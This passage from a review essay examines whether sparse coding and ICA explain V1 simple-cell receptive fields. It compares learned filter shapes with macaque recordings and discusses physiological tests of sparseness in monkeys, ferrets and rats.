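At $t = 0$ the projection $u$ is the first source alone, and at 45 degrees it mixes the two equally. If the sources are uncorrelated, the variance of $u$ is 1 at every angle. For independent Laplacian sources the excess kurtosis is

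$$3\,(\cos^4 t + \sin^4 t)$$

which falls from 3 on an axis to 1.5 at 45 degrees. The mean absolute value, which an L1 penalty lowers, rises from 0.707 to 0.75. A rule that seeks high kurtosis and a rule that seeks a low L1 penalty therefore both settle on an axis, and both recover the original sources.

| Sources | Excess kurtosis on an axis | Excess kurtosis at 45 degrees | Mean absolute value on an axis | Mean absolute value at 45 degrees |
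|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 3 | 1.5 | 0.707 | 0.750 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Gaussian with a shared contrast | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.866 | 0.816 |

With Gaussian sources, every angle gives the same values. An algorithm will still return a direction, but which one depends on the random start.

The third row illustrates the earlier point about contrast with two Gaussian values multiplied by the same random contrast, whose square is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability. The mean absolute value is almost as low as that of a pure Laplacian source, but it is the same at every angle. A penalty can select a filter only if the distribution has longer tails in some directions than in others.

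An L1 penalty gives the wrong answer when the sources are uniform, meaning that they take all values in a range equally often. The mean absolute value is then lowest at 45 degrees, so the penalty selects an equal mixture of the sources. Searching for the highest kurtosis selects the same mixture. Maximizing the mean absolute value or minimizing the kurtosis would find the true sources.

The penalty thus selects among directions that already differ in the data. Neither L1 nor kurtosis refers to edges, position or even two-dimensional images. The algorithm learns Gabor-like filters from photographs because the distributions of whitened photographs have especially long tails in those directions.

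### Apparent structure in pure noise

The Gaussian row assumes unlimited data. With few samples in many dimensions, a search can find a direction in which pure noise looks structured.

An extreme case is 100 random points in a space of 99 dimensions. A direction has 99 weights, and an added constant makes 100 adjustable numbers, enough to give each point any value. If 95 of the values were set to zero and the other five were large, the direction would look like a very sparse unit. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a result by Pires and Branco that extends this to two-dimensional views. When the number of dimensions is at least the number of points minus one, any chosen arrangement of the points, such as a ring, appears in some view of the data, up to stretching and shifting.

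Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, worked out what happens between the extremes for Gaussian noise as both the number of dimensions $p$ and the number of samples $n$ grow. If $p/n$ goes to infinity, then for any distribution there is a direction along which the samples approximately follow it. If $p/n$ settles at a finite value above zero, only some non-Gaussian shapes are possible, and directions that use only a few of the $p$ variables look Gaussian. If $p/n$ goes to zero, every direction looks Gaussian.

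Even if such a direction exists, an algorithm may not be able to find it. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) determines exactly which distributions a broad class of algorithms, including many gradient-based ones, can reach in Gaussian noise. It describes each reachable distribution as the end point of a random walk with adjustable step sizes. If every step has size 1, the distribution is Gaussian. In the simplest version, the average squared difference between the step sizes and 1 is at most $p/n$, so the algorithms can find less false structure when there are more samples.

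This is a small worry for the edge filters. Brito and Gerstner had 256 dimensions and a million patches, a ratio of about 0.0003, and Bell and Sejnowski had a ratio of about 0.008. Patches from the same photograph resemble one another, so the effective ratios are higher, but probably still low. The filters' shape is also evidence against chance. White Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so a direction that looks sparse by accident should resemble a random pattern of pixels, but these filters are smooth, compact bars. Researchers who judge a direction only by how sparse its values are can't make this check.

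Finding real structure also takes data. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) hid one non-Gaussian direction in $d$-dimensional noise and asked how many samples an algorithm needs to recover it. FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, needs on the order of $d^4$, while the best efficient methods need on the order of $d^2$. Bell and Sejnowski had 17,595 patches with 144 dimensions, for which those figures are about 430 million and 20,736, ignoring constant factors. Their success is less puzzling because FastICA recovered a non-Gaussian direction from real photographs with about $d^2$ samples, which Ricci and colleagues attribute to the strong non-Gaussianity of real images.

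### Filters without a sparsity penalty

Some networks learn similar filters without being trained to produce a sparse code. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs. They added random noise to each image and trained the network to reconstruct the clean version, with no penalty on activity. As the noise increased, fewer units responded to each image, and many units learned receptive fields like those in V1. With even more noise, the Gabor-like fields became spots with a surrounding ring.

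This route is not fully independent of a sparsity penalty, because the noise supplies one. A ReLU unit passes noise on when its input is above zero and blocks it when the input is far below zero, so the network can reduce its error by keeping most units off. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues derive a term for sparse activity from the noisy objective.

Networks that learn to classify photographs are further removed from sparse coding, but the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also contains many Gabor-like filters. Ricci and colleagues compared these with filters that ICA learned from 100,000 patches of ImageNet, the labelled photographs used to train AlexNet, and the two sets look alike. They also followed three classifiers during training. The excess kurtosis of the first layer's outputs stayed near zero at first and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, which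 is when AlexNet's Gabor-like filters formed. The timing suggests that the classifiers pick up the same long-tailed directions as ICA, though it doesn't prove that the tails cause the filters. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) reports a matching order, in which image classifiers first learn to use the strength of each spatial frequency and only later its phase, on which edges depend.

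The method used to compute the weight changes seems to have little effect on the filters. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) compares backpropagation, the standard method, with two alternatives that rely on random perturbations of the network's activity. All three produced broadly Gabor-like filters on ImageNet, although the filters from one alternative also had fine speckle.

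Training on photographs doesn't always produce edge filters. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) describes a network trained on ImageNet by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. When the alteration was a shift in position, almost all of the 256 filters were sine waves that filled the whole filter. The objective explains this at least partly, because shifting an image and wrapping it around at the edges leaves the strength of every spatial frequency unchanged, so sine waves suit the task. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), four learning rules trained on CIFAR-10 produced patches of opposing colours. Their scores for Gabor-like structure ranged from 1.73 to 1.99, compared with 1.73 for random weights. The spread within each rule was about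 0.4 to 0.5, larger than any difference between the rules. The noise-trained autoencoder did learn V1-like fields from CIFAR-10, so the images can't be the only reason these rules didn't.

The images therefore determine the filters only for some learning objectives. Photographs have long-tailed directions that look like edges, and a large family of objectives selects them, but other objectives select something else from the same photographs. A match with V1 is some evidence that the cortex uses an objective from this family, but very weak evidence about which one.

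### Which statistics make a filter local

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, used artificial images with controlled statistics to find out which property of images makes a filter local. They passed each pixel of smooth Gaussian noise through an S-shaped function. A steep function pushes most pixels toward one of two values, which creates sharp borders between light and dark regions. They then trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to tell images with coarse regions from images with fine ones, and it reached an accuracy above 98 percent. About half its neurons developed localized receptive fields, and the rest learned mixtures of waves.

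For comparison, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images with exactly the same correlations between pairs of pixels. The network did the task almost as well, but none of its receptive fields were localized. They measured this with the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}$$

which is 1 for a filter that uses a single pixel and about 0.001 for one that spreads evenly over all 784. It stayed near zero throughout training on the Gaussian images. In a simplified model with one neuron, Ingrosso and Goldt could also delete the non-Gaussian term from the learning equation while leaving the images alone, and the localization disappeared.

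This control is clean, but it used a classifier and artificial images. The counterpart for sparse coding would be to scramble the phases of the photographs and rerun the 1996 algorithm. If scrambling made the patches Gaussian, then no filter should be preferred, as in the two-source example. But photographs differ in which frequencies and orientations are strong, and scrambling preserves those differences, so a picture of tree trunks would keep its bias toward vertical structure. Some grating filters might then have longer-tailed responses than others, but localized edges should still not appear, because scrambling removes any special position.

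Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, narrowed down which departure from Gaussian statistics matters. They derived an equation for the early learning of a single ReLU neuron on a task like Ingrosso and Goldt's, in which the distribution of values at a single pixel determines how quickly large weights grow relative to small ones. If pixel values cluster at two extremes, so that their excess kurtosis is negative, the region with the largest weights grows fastest until a single bump remains. If the pixel values have long tails, the growth evens out and the neuron learns a wave. On data whose pixels are always $+1$ or $-1$, which gives the lowest possible excess kurtosis, $-2$, the equation correctly predicted the position of the bump in 26 of 28 runs.

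This effect is the opposite of what the literature on sparse coding would suggest. ICA doesn't show it. When Lufkin and colleagues ran FastICA on data whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66, it learned localized filters where their neuron would have learned waves. They also tested the neuron on data resembling the shared-contrast row of the table, with tails so long that the kurtosis of the neuron's input was infinite. The neuron learned a sine wave, as their theory predicted. The kurtosis of a neuron's input therefore can't by itself explain why its filter is local.

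It isn't clear how far this theory applies to photographs. Bell and Sejnowski's whitened pixels had long-tailed distributions, and for such pixels the single-neuron theory predicts waves. Yet sparse coding and ICA learn localized edges from whitened photographs, so at least those methods must reach them by another mechanism. Lufkin and colleagues suggest natural images as a next test. Their model neurons also weren't selective for orientation, the property Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells are best known for.

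## Where the predicted filters and recorded neurons differ

The general resemblance between learned filters and V1 can't show which rule the cortex follows, but finer details might. Filters can differ in the number and length of their stripes and in how widely their sizes vary, and physiologists have measured all of these in real cells. When researchers compared the filters with those measurements, they found several mismatches and traced some details of the filters to choices they make before learning starts.

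### What the pixel grid contributes

For *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (1998), van Hateren and van der Schaaf took 4,212 pictures of woods, open landscapes and towns, a much larger collection than earlier studies had used, and ran ICA separately on many subsets of them. A typical run used 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels from just over 100 consecutive pictures. They then compared the filters with published measurements of macaque simple cells, using a test of whether two distributions could be the same. A small p-value means the distributions probably differ.

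| Property | p-value | Adjustment before the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Range of spatial frequencies a filter responds to | above 0.26 | None |
| Range of orientations a filter responds to | above 0.18 | None |
| Length | above 0.68 | Filter lengths rescaled to fit the cells |
| Ratio of length to width | above 0.47 | Cell widths estimated from the central bar |
| Preferred spatial frequency | below 0.001 | Position on the axis chosen freely |

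The first four properties match well, though the test was lenient. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the full spread between different sets of pictures as the margin of error for the filters. This is reasonable if the visual world varies that much, but wide margins make a mismatch harder to detect.

The last property, preferred spatial frequency, doesn't match at all. Simple cells prefer a wide range of frequencies, from coarse to fine, while nearly all the filters preferred frequencies close to the finest that the pixel grid can carry. Shifting the filters along the frequency axis couldn't fix this, because their range was too narrow. The filters' scale also depended on preprocessing. Before running ICA, the researchers used PCA to reduce each patch from 324 dimensions to 240. When they kept only 160, 80 or 40 dimensions, the filters changed in scale but little else.

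The grid affected orientation too. ICA produced too many horizontal and vertical filters. To test whether horizons and tree trunks were the cause, van Hateren and van der Schaaf rotated every patch by a random angle, so that the patches as a whole had no preferred orientation. The excess shrank only somewhat, so the square grid must have caused much of it. After correcting for the grid, they found only a small excess, which they attributed to photographers lining up the camera with structures in the scene.

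In early runs, about 30 percent of the filters had no orientation. These filters covered only a few pixels, and their power was spread equally over the four corners of the frequency spectrum, where the finest diagonal patterns lie. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf judged them to be artefacts of the grid and left them out. The later reduction to 240 dimensions produced only oriented filters, so they didn't have to exclude any by hand. Their reasons were sensible, but they had in effect decided not to count unoriented filters as a result.

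The choice of scenes also affected the filters. One set of pictures showed mostly grass and reeds beside water, and another showed trees and foliage inside a wood. The two sets looked similar at a glance but gave visibly different filters. Many of the waterside filters responded to a range of orientations close to 30 degrees wide, while the woodland filters varied more. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf took this as a sign that natural images contain more independent components than a single patch has dimensions, which is an argument for an overcomplete dictionary.

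They thought video would probably be needed to resolve the mismatch in scale. In a preliminary analysis of video, ICA produced many filters for coarse patterns, which were associated with fast motion in the scene.

### Counting the stripes

Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, compared the full two-dimensional shapes of the predicted filters and the cells' receptive fields. Ringach recorded from anaesthetised macaques while showing them rapid sequences of random gratings, and reconstructed each receptive field from the gratings that tended to precede the cell's spikes. These fields are so small that an eye movement of a thirtieth of a degree can shift the measured phase by 48 degrees. Ringach therefore discarded 37 of 107 measurements as unstable, leaving 70 cells.

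Gabor functions fitted these cells well. Ringach plotted each receptive field by the width and length of its envelope in wavelengths, $n_x = \sigma_x f$ and $n_y = \sigma_y f$. A field's place on the plot doesn't depend on its position, orientation, scale or phase, so the plot compares shape alone.

To read the plot, take a field with a bright bar in the middle. The dark bars on either side lie half a cycle away, where the envelope has fallen to

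$$e^{-1/(8n_x^2)}$$

of its peak. At $n_x = 0.1$ this is practically zero, so the field has no visible flanks, and if $n_y$ is also small it looks like a round blob. At $n_x = 0.25$ the dark bars have 14 percent of the strength of the central one. At $n_x = 0.5$ they have 61 percent, and a further pair of bright bars appears with 14 percent. Blobs therefore lie near the origin of the plot, and fields with many stripes lie to the right.

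The macaque cells fell roughly along a curve starting near the origin, so cells with more stripes also tended to have longer stripes. Half of the cells lay within 0.43 of the origin. Many of those nearest the origin were blobs, which respond to a broad range of orientations and to coarse patterns.

Ringach then added filters that other researchers had learned from photographs. The ICA filters clustered in one small area to the right of the cells. The sparse coding filters were more scattered, but the vast majority also lay to the right. Both methods therefore produced filters with too many stripes, and neither produced many of the broadly tuned blobs that are common in every layer of macaque V1.

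The phases of the sparse coding filters only partly matched those of the macaque cells. The cells clustered at the two extremes, with either a bar or an edge in the middle. The filters tended to have an edge in the middle, as did the cells with narrow tuning, but the filters had no cluster with a bar in the middle.

This comparison also depended on preprocessing. The ICA filters came from van Hateren and colleagues, and Ringach reported results for a set with reduced dimensions. In the 1998 study, the same kind of reduction eliminated every filter without an orientation, so it may explain part of the shortage of blob-like filters. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the eliminated filters had their power at the highest spatial frequencies, whereas the cells that ICA failed to reproduce respond to coarse patterns.

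Ringach considered it premature to reject the principles behind sparse coding and ICA because of the mismatch. The predicted shapes depend on the preprocessing, the choice of images, the algorithm and whether the images move, and nobody had explored these effects thoroughly. It was also possible that the role of simple cells isn't to represent the whole image, or that squared error is the wrong measure of how well they represent it. Ringach released the measurements as a benchmark for later models.

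### Limiting the number of active units

Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, attributed the mismatch to the form of the penalty. The 1996 algorithm, often called Sparsenet, discourages strong activity but lets many units stay weakly active. Rehn and Sommer instead penalized the number of active units, adding a fixed amount $\theta$ to half the squared error for each one, however strong its activity.

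With dictionary elements of length one, a unit with activity $a$ can reduce the error term by at most $a^2/2$, so switching it on is worthwhile only if $|a|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\theta}$. At the model's value of $\theta = 0.31$, this threshold is about 0.79, so units are either silent or clearly active. Finding the best set of active units is a hard combinatorial problem, and the network solves it only approximately.

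Silencing the weak units in a Sparsenet code doesn't give the same result. Rehn and Sommer tried this on small patches and readjusted the remaining activities to fit the image as well as possible, but the new network reconstructed the images better than this modified code at every level of sparsity they tested.

To compare their new network and Sparsenet with the cortex, Rehn and Sommer trained both models on whitened patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with three times as many units as input dimensions. They fitted Gabor functions to 447 receptive fields from the new network, 302 from Sparsenet and 146 from macaque cells, whose recordings Ringach supplied. The new network's fields covered much the same range of shapes as the cells' fields, from blobs to fields with many stripes. Rehn and Sommer attribute this to how few units are active at once, so that each unit learns from a small, tightly selected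 set of patches.

Their Sparsenet produced a narrow range of edge detectors, with no blobs and no fields with many stripes, whereas Ringach had found that sparse coding produced fields with too many stripes. Two implementations of nominally the same algorithm thus failed to match the recorded neurons in different ways, which is a reason to be careful about treating either set of filters as what sparse coding predicts.

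To update one connection, these algorithms need the activities and weights of all the other units, which is much more information than a real synapse has access to. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, built a network, SAILnet, that doesn't need this information. Its input connections follow a Hebbian rule. Inhibition between two units grows when they fire together too often, and each unit adjusts its threshold to keep its average firing rate near a target. The units send only spikes, and because the target is low, few of them are active at once.

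SAILnet had 1,536 units for patches of 256 pixels, and it also learned blobs, Gabor-like fields and long edge detectors. On Ringach's plot, 299 of its fields spanned the region that the macaque cells occupy. However, the fitting procedure worked for only 116 of the 250 macaque fields in the dataset, so the comparison leaves out more than half. Covering the same region is also a weaker result than matching the distribution, since a network could produce every shape found in the cortex but in the wrong proportions.

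### Larger dictionaries

A larger dictionary can also produce more diverse filters, without a limit on the number of active units. In *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (2009), Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland kept the ordinary L1 penalty and changed the size of the dictionary. Their preprocessing left about 100 meaningful dimensions in a patch of 256 pixels, so they began with 100 elements. These looked like the familiar Gabor functions, and most had similar bandwidths. They then trained dictionaries about 2.5, 5 and 10 times as large, each with 10, 5 and 1 percent of the elements active on average.

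As either the dictionary's size or the sparsity increased, the single cluster of Gabor-like elements broke up. In the largest and sparsest dictionary, with 1,024 elements, Olshausen and colleagues identified three families: long ridges, round blobs at several scales, and gratings. They suggest that ridges describe edges and contours, while blobs suit corners and the ends of lines. In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding* (2013), Olshausen again found new types of element as the dictionary approached 10 times overcomplete. The larger dictionaries described images just as accurately with a lower L1 penalty, but were only modestly better at removing noise.

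These results weaken the case that V1's blobs require a limit on the number of active units. They are also evidence against blaming the missing blobs on sparse coding in general, because the 1996 dictionary was only about twice overcomplete. But the 2009 study compared dictionary elements with one another, not with recorded cells, and a unit's receptive field can differ from its dictionary element.

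Anatomy doesn't settle how large the dictionary should be. Rehn and Sommer cite an estimate that roughly 100,000 V1 neurons analyse signals from a 14-by-14 array of input fibres, or about 500 neurons per fibre, which is a far higher ratio than in any of these simulations. If the filter shapes keep changing as dictionaries grow, a match at three or six times overcomplete might not hold at 500 times.

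*Local Geometry Constraints in V1 with Deep Recurrent Autoencoders* (Huml, Tasissa and Ba, 2022) compared the original form of sparse coding with macaque data again and still found mismatches. Sparse coding produced far too many narrowly tuned filters and too few blobs, and the phases of its filters were heavily skewed toward one extreme. Its results also depended on the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. It learned Gabor-like filters only when $\lambda$ was close to 0.01, and failed to learn them at 0.001.

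Huml and colleagues proposed another penalty,

$$R(z) = \sum_i z_i\,\lVert x - d_i\rVert^2$$

which makes an element more expensive to use the less it resembles the patch. With this penalty, their network learned more blobs, and the phases became more balanced. It also tolerated changes in $\lambda$ over several orders of magnitude. But the network requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, which the original algorithm doesn't, so the new penalty may not deserve all the credit.

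### Choosing the penalty after seeing the cells

Rehn and Sommer's title says that their network "predicts" the diverse shapes of receptive fields. However, they set $\theta$ by trying values across several orders of magnitude and keeping, for each model, the one whose receptive fields best matched the macaque cells. The cells also influenced their question, because they had set out to explain the mismatch that Ringach found.

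A match found after trying several settings can still be evidence for a model, but weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct model would match the cells 95 percent of the time and an incorrect one 20 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, a match with settings fixed in advance would raise confidence in the model to about 83 percent. If researchers instead try five settings and report the best, and the settings succeed or fail independently, an incorrect model has a 67 percent chance of matching with at least one of them. A match would then raise confidence to only about 59 percent, if the correct model's chance stays at 95 percent.

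This probably overstates the problem for Rehn and Sommer. Neighbouring settings give similar filters, so the five attempts were not independent, and their spot checks suggested that fine adjustments made little difference. Adjusting one number also can't make a model fit every cloud of points. Sparsenet had the same opportunity to match the cells but didn't. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that, with a dictionary of that size, a penalty on the number of active units gives more realistic shapes than Sparsenet's penalty. It is weaker evidence that V1 limits the number of active neurons, because a larger dictionary with an L1 penalty can also produce blobs.

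Rehn and Sommer had reasons for their penalty that don't depend on receptive fields. Spikes use energy, and in their simulations the new code needed almost ten times fewer spikes to identify an image than Sparsenet's did. They also cite work showing that associative memories store patterns most efficiently when few neurons are active. These arguments make the penalty more plausible in advance, but they don't determine a value for $\theta$.

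A stricter approach is to choose the settings from the photographs alone and look at the cells only afterwards. In *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2007) compared models with different levels of sparsity and dictionary sizes by how probable each model made natural images. The best models were extremely sparse but only modestly overcomplete. This supports a strong preference for sparsity but not dictionaries 10 times overcomplete, although the result for size applies only to the family of long-tailed distributions they assumed.

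Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, also estimated sparsity from the images, and pointed out that an earlier study had chosen the level that best fitted the recordings. They compared two models in which each element is either present or absent. One adds the elements together, as sparse coding does. In the other, the element with the largest absolute value at a pixel determines that pixel, which roughly imitates one object hiding another. With sparsity estimated from the images, the additive model produced few blobs, while the occlusion model consistently produced many.

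Bornschein and colleagues offer an explanation. Adding two crossed Gabor functions at half strength gives something close to a blob, so an additive model with adjustable weights gains little from a separate blob element. If the elements can only be on or off, their sum is too strong, and storing blobs becomes more useful. If the model keeps only the larger value at each point, no combination of Gabor functions gives a blob, so the model must learn blobs separately. On this account, V1's blobs reflect how objects overlap in scenes more than the form of a sparsity penalty.

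The occlusion model doesn't match perfectly either, since it tended to produce a higher share of blobs than recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice show. Both the share of blobs and the shapes of the Gabor-like fields also changed when Bornschein and colleagues used standard whitening instead of a preprocessing filter that imitates the input to V1. The occlusion model still produced far more blobs than the additive one under every kind of preprocessing they tried, so that difference is more trustworthy than the exact shares.

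By this point, models with a penalty per active unit, a target firing rate, a very large dictionary, a distance-weighted penalty and an occlusion rule had all produced blobs, so comparing shapes again would do little to separate them. But some of the models also make predictions about things their designers hadn't used to choose the settings. Bornschein and colleagues' additive model predicts a larger difference between the response to two crossing lines and the responses to each line alone than their occlusion model does. SAILnet predicts that the strengths of inhibitory connections between simple cells are approximately lognormal, with many weak connections and a few very strong ones. When Zylberberg and colleagues published this prediction, nobody knew the actual distribution.

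## Testing the sparse code on the cortex itself

According to the sparse coding hypothesis, few neurons in V1 should be active when an animal looks at a natural scene, and the neurons should compete to represent it. Physiologists can test these predictions about activity by recording from the cortex, without comparing filter shapes.

### Two kinds of sparseness

Brito and Gerstner's two meanings of "sparse" are known in physiology as lifetime sparseness and population sparseness. Lifetime sparseness describes one neuron's responses to many images, and population sparseness describes many neurons' responses to one image. The two can differ. If each of ten neurons responds to exactly one of ten images, lifetime sparseness is the same whichever images they prefer. But if every neuron prefers a different image, only one is active at a time, whereas if all ten prefer the same image, they all fire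 together for that image and stay silent for the other nine. The penalty in sparse coding acts on population sparseness.

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, measured lifetime sparseness with

$$S = \frac{1 - \big(\tfrac1n\sum_i r_i\big)^2 \big/ \big(\tfrac1n\sum_i r_i^2\big)}{1 - 1/n}$$

where $r_i$ is a neuron's average response to frame $i$ of a movie with $n$ frames. $S$ is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every frame and 1 if it responds to only one. Summing over neurons instead of frames gives a measure of population sparseness.

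The measure is sensitive to background firing. A neuron that fires ten spikes on each of 10 frames and none on the other 90 has an $S$ of 0.91. If it also fires one extra spike on every frame, $S$ falls to 0.70, although its preferences haven't changed.

$S$ can also be high when the input has no sparse structure. Passing white Gaussian noise through any linear filter, even a random one, and setting the negative outputs to zero gives an $S$ of $1 - 1/\pi$, or about 0.68. A value of $S$ by itself is therefore poor evidence for a sparse code, and comparisons between conditions are more useful.

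### Stimulating the surround

Vinje and Gallant compared the responses of 61 neurons in two awake macaques to movies of different sizes. The movies imitated what reaches a neuron as a monkey's eyes jump around a photograph. Some covered only the classical receptive field, the region where a stimulus can make the cell fire. Others extended into the surround, which can strengthen or weaken the cell's response.

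| Movie diameter, relative to the classical receptive field | Mean $S$ | Mean $S$ after averaging within each fixation | Kurtosis of responses pooled over all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 10.2 |

Responses were sparser for larger movies. Part of this increase in sparseness came from the burst of spikes after each simulated eye movement, but the increase remained when Vinje and Gallant averaged the responses within each fixation. Different neurons also responded less alike when the movies were larger. If each neuron's responses are treated as a vector with one entry per frame, the angle between two neurons' vectors averaged 51 degrees for the smallest movies and 67 degrees for the largest.

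Sparse coding predicts this kind of effect because neurons that represent neighbouring parts of a scene should suppress one another when their elements overlap. Researchers can't test for this competition by examining filter shapes. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) showed that a single sparse coding model reproduces a wide variety of known surround effects.

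The result has other possible explanations, though. In the 36 cells that Vinje and Gallant examined more closely, the surround suppressed responses about 4.5 times as often as it enhanced them. Suppression that only removes weak responses raises $S$ whatever its purpose, as removing the background spike does in the example above. In a control with 22 neurons, random sequences of gratings gave about the same sparseness as the natural movies. Vinje and Gallant suggested that both kinds of stimulus contain the oriented patterns that cause the effect. This is plausible, but it means the measurement doesn't show that the code is specially suited to natural scenes.

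The population evidence is also indirect. Vinje and Gallant recorded the neurons separately and pooled their responses, so they couldn't count how many fired at once. Pooling neurons with different average firing rates can lengthen the tails of the response distribution.

Later recordings showed a wide range of sparseness. In a large imaging study quoted by Graham, de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute concluded that "visual responses in mouse cortex were highly sparse" in all the areas and layers they examined. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* reports that Tang and colleagues imaged V1 in awake monkeys and found average lifetime sparseness of 0.49 and 0.41 in two animals. It also reports higher sparseness when animals moved their eyes over an image than when the image appeared in front of them. *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret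 Primary Visual Cortex* (Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson, 2009) reports that in anaesthetized ferrets, 12 of 89 neurons responded to fewer than 5 percent of natural scenes, but half responded to more than 25 percent.

*Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* cites work by Haider and colleagues in which stimulating the surround made excitatory cells sparser and inhibitory cells less sparse. This is at least compatible with sparse coding, because some cells have to supply the inhibition that keeps the others quiet.

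### Ferrets growing up and rats falling asleep

Selective neurons produce fairly sparse activity whether or not the cortex minimizes anything. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) therefore tested whether sparseness changes in the direction that sparse coding predicts. They first trained an ordinary sparse coding model on photographs and found that lifetime sparseness and two measures of population sparseness all rose during learning. They expected the same rise in a young animal learning about the visual world.

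They then recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets between eye opening, at about 29 days old, and adulthood. Each animal watched film scenes for a total of 25 minutes while 16 electrodes recorded spikes. All three measures of sparseness fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65 for lifetime sparseness and −0.75 and −0.79 for the population measures. The neurons also became more statistically dependent on one another, whereas efficient coding is usually supposed to reduce such redundancy.

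A second experiment looked at the inner loop, the competition that selects a sparse description of each image. Berkes and colleagues illustrate it with two units that must satisfy

$$x_1 + 1.3\,x_2 = 2$$

Either unit can do this alone, with $x_1 = 2$ or $x_2 \approx 1.54$, and a sparse code should favour these solutions over mixtures of the two units. But the units can settle on one solution only if each unit's activity affects the other's. When Berkes and colleagues weakened the connections between units in their trained model, several units responded to the same part of the image and all three measures of sparseness fell.

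The anaesthetic isoflurane should have a similar effect, because at low concentrations it disrupts signals within the cortex but leaves the visual input mostly intact. Berkes and colleagues recorded 39 units in three rats, awake and at four depths of anaesthesia, while the rats watched a film from a camera worn on the head of a person walking through woods. Sparseness rose with the dose on all three measures. A flashing light still produced clear responses under anaesthesia, with no significant drop in signal-to-noise ratio, so visual input was still reaching the cortex.

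Anaesthesia also reduced background firing, which can raise $S$ without any change in what neurons prefer. This probably isn't the full explanation, because the third measure, the share of units below a threshold, rose too, and it is designed to be insensitive to a constant background. Anaesthesia does much more than weaken competition, which is a harder problem. An awake brain may send signals about movement, attention or the wider scene to V1, and these could make activity denser even if competition is making it sparser. That would also reconcile the rat results with Vinje and Gallant's finding in monkeys that more context in the image made responses sparser. These two experiments can't show whether this happened.

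Electrodes that pick up several cells at once make activity look denser than it is. Berkes and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that it doesn't affect comparisons between ages or doses. That seems reasonable as long as the number of cells per electrode stays about the same.

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, challenged the prediction about development. They used SAILnet, the spiking network from the previous section, in which each unit adjusts its threshold to maintain a target firing rate. When the network started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, its activity was sparser than the target and became less sparse as it learned. When it started with low thresholds and weak inhibition, its activity became sparser. The two networks ended up with similar sparseness and receptive fields.

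The original 1996 algorithm could do the same. Zylberberg and DeWeese ran Olshausen and Field's published code and changed only the size of the random starting elements. Small elements require large weights to reconstruct an image, and the penalty on large weights switches off the units that help only a little. The code therefore starts very sparse and becomes less sparse as the elements grow. When the starting elements were ten times larger, sparseness rose instead.

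This is a good reply to the ferret result, but if sparse coding is compatible with either trend, then neither trend is evidence for it unless somebody measures the starting state independently. Berkes and colleagues also found that the ferrets' neurons became more statistically dependent with age, which the reply doesn't explain, because SAILnet's inhibitory connections learn to reduce correlations between units. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledged this problem and said that the difference between awake and anaesthetized animals might be another.

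Researchers can also change what a developing animal sees. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) compared three sparse coding models with animals raised under six kinds of abnormal visual input. All three models closely matched the changes in receptive fields under every condition. This is better evidence that experience shapes the fields than a match under normal conditions, where a genetic programme might produce the same fields. But the models did about equally well, so the results do little to show which one is right. Brito and Gerstner's Hebbian model neuron also responded to misaligned eyes as real neurons do.

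### Which neurons get recorded

Olshausen, whose algorithm had started much of this work, argued in 2004 that neuroscientists were overestimating how well they understood V1. His slides for *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* describe biases in how physiologists choose neurons to record, images to show and theories to favor. Olshausen and Field published a fuller version of the argument in 2005 as *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?*

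An experimenter lowering an electrode into the cortex tends to stop at a neuron that produces large, frequent spikes and responds to the test stimulus. Olshausen estimated that this practice misses 5 to 10 percent of neurons because their spikes are small, another 5 to 10 percent because they seem unresponsive, and 50 to 60 percent because they rarely fire. Allowing for overlap, he estimated that physiologists had adequately sampled about 40 percent of the population, a figure he called generous.

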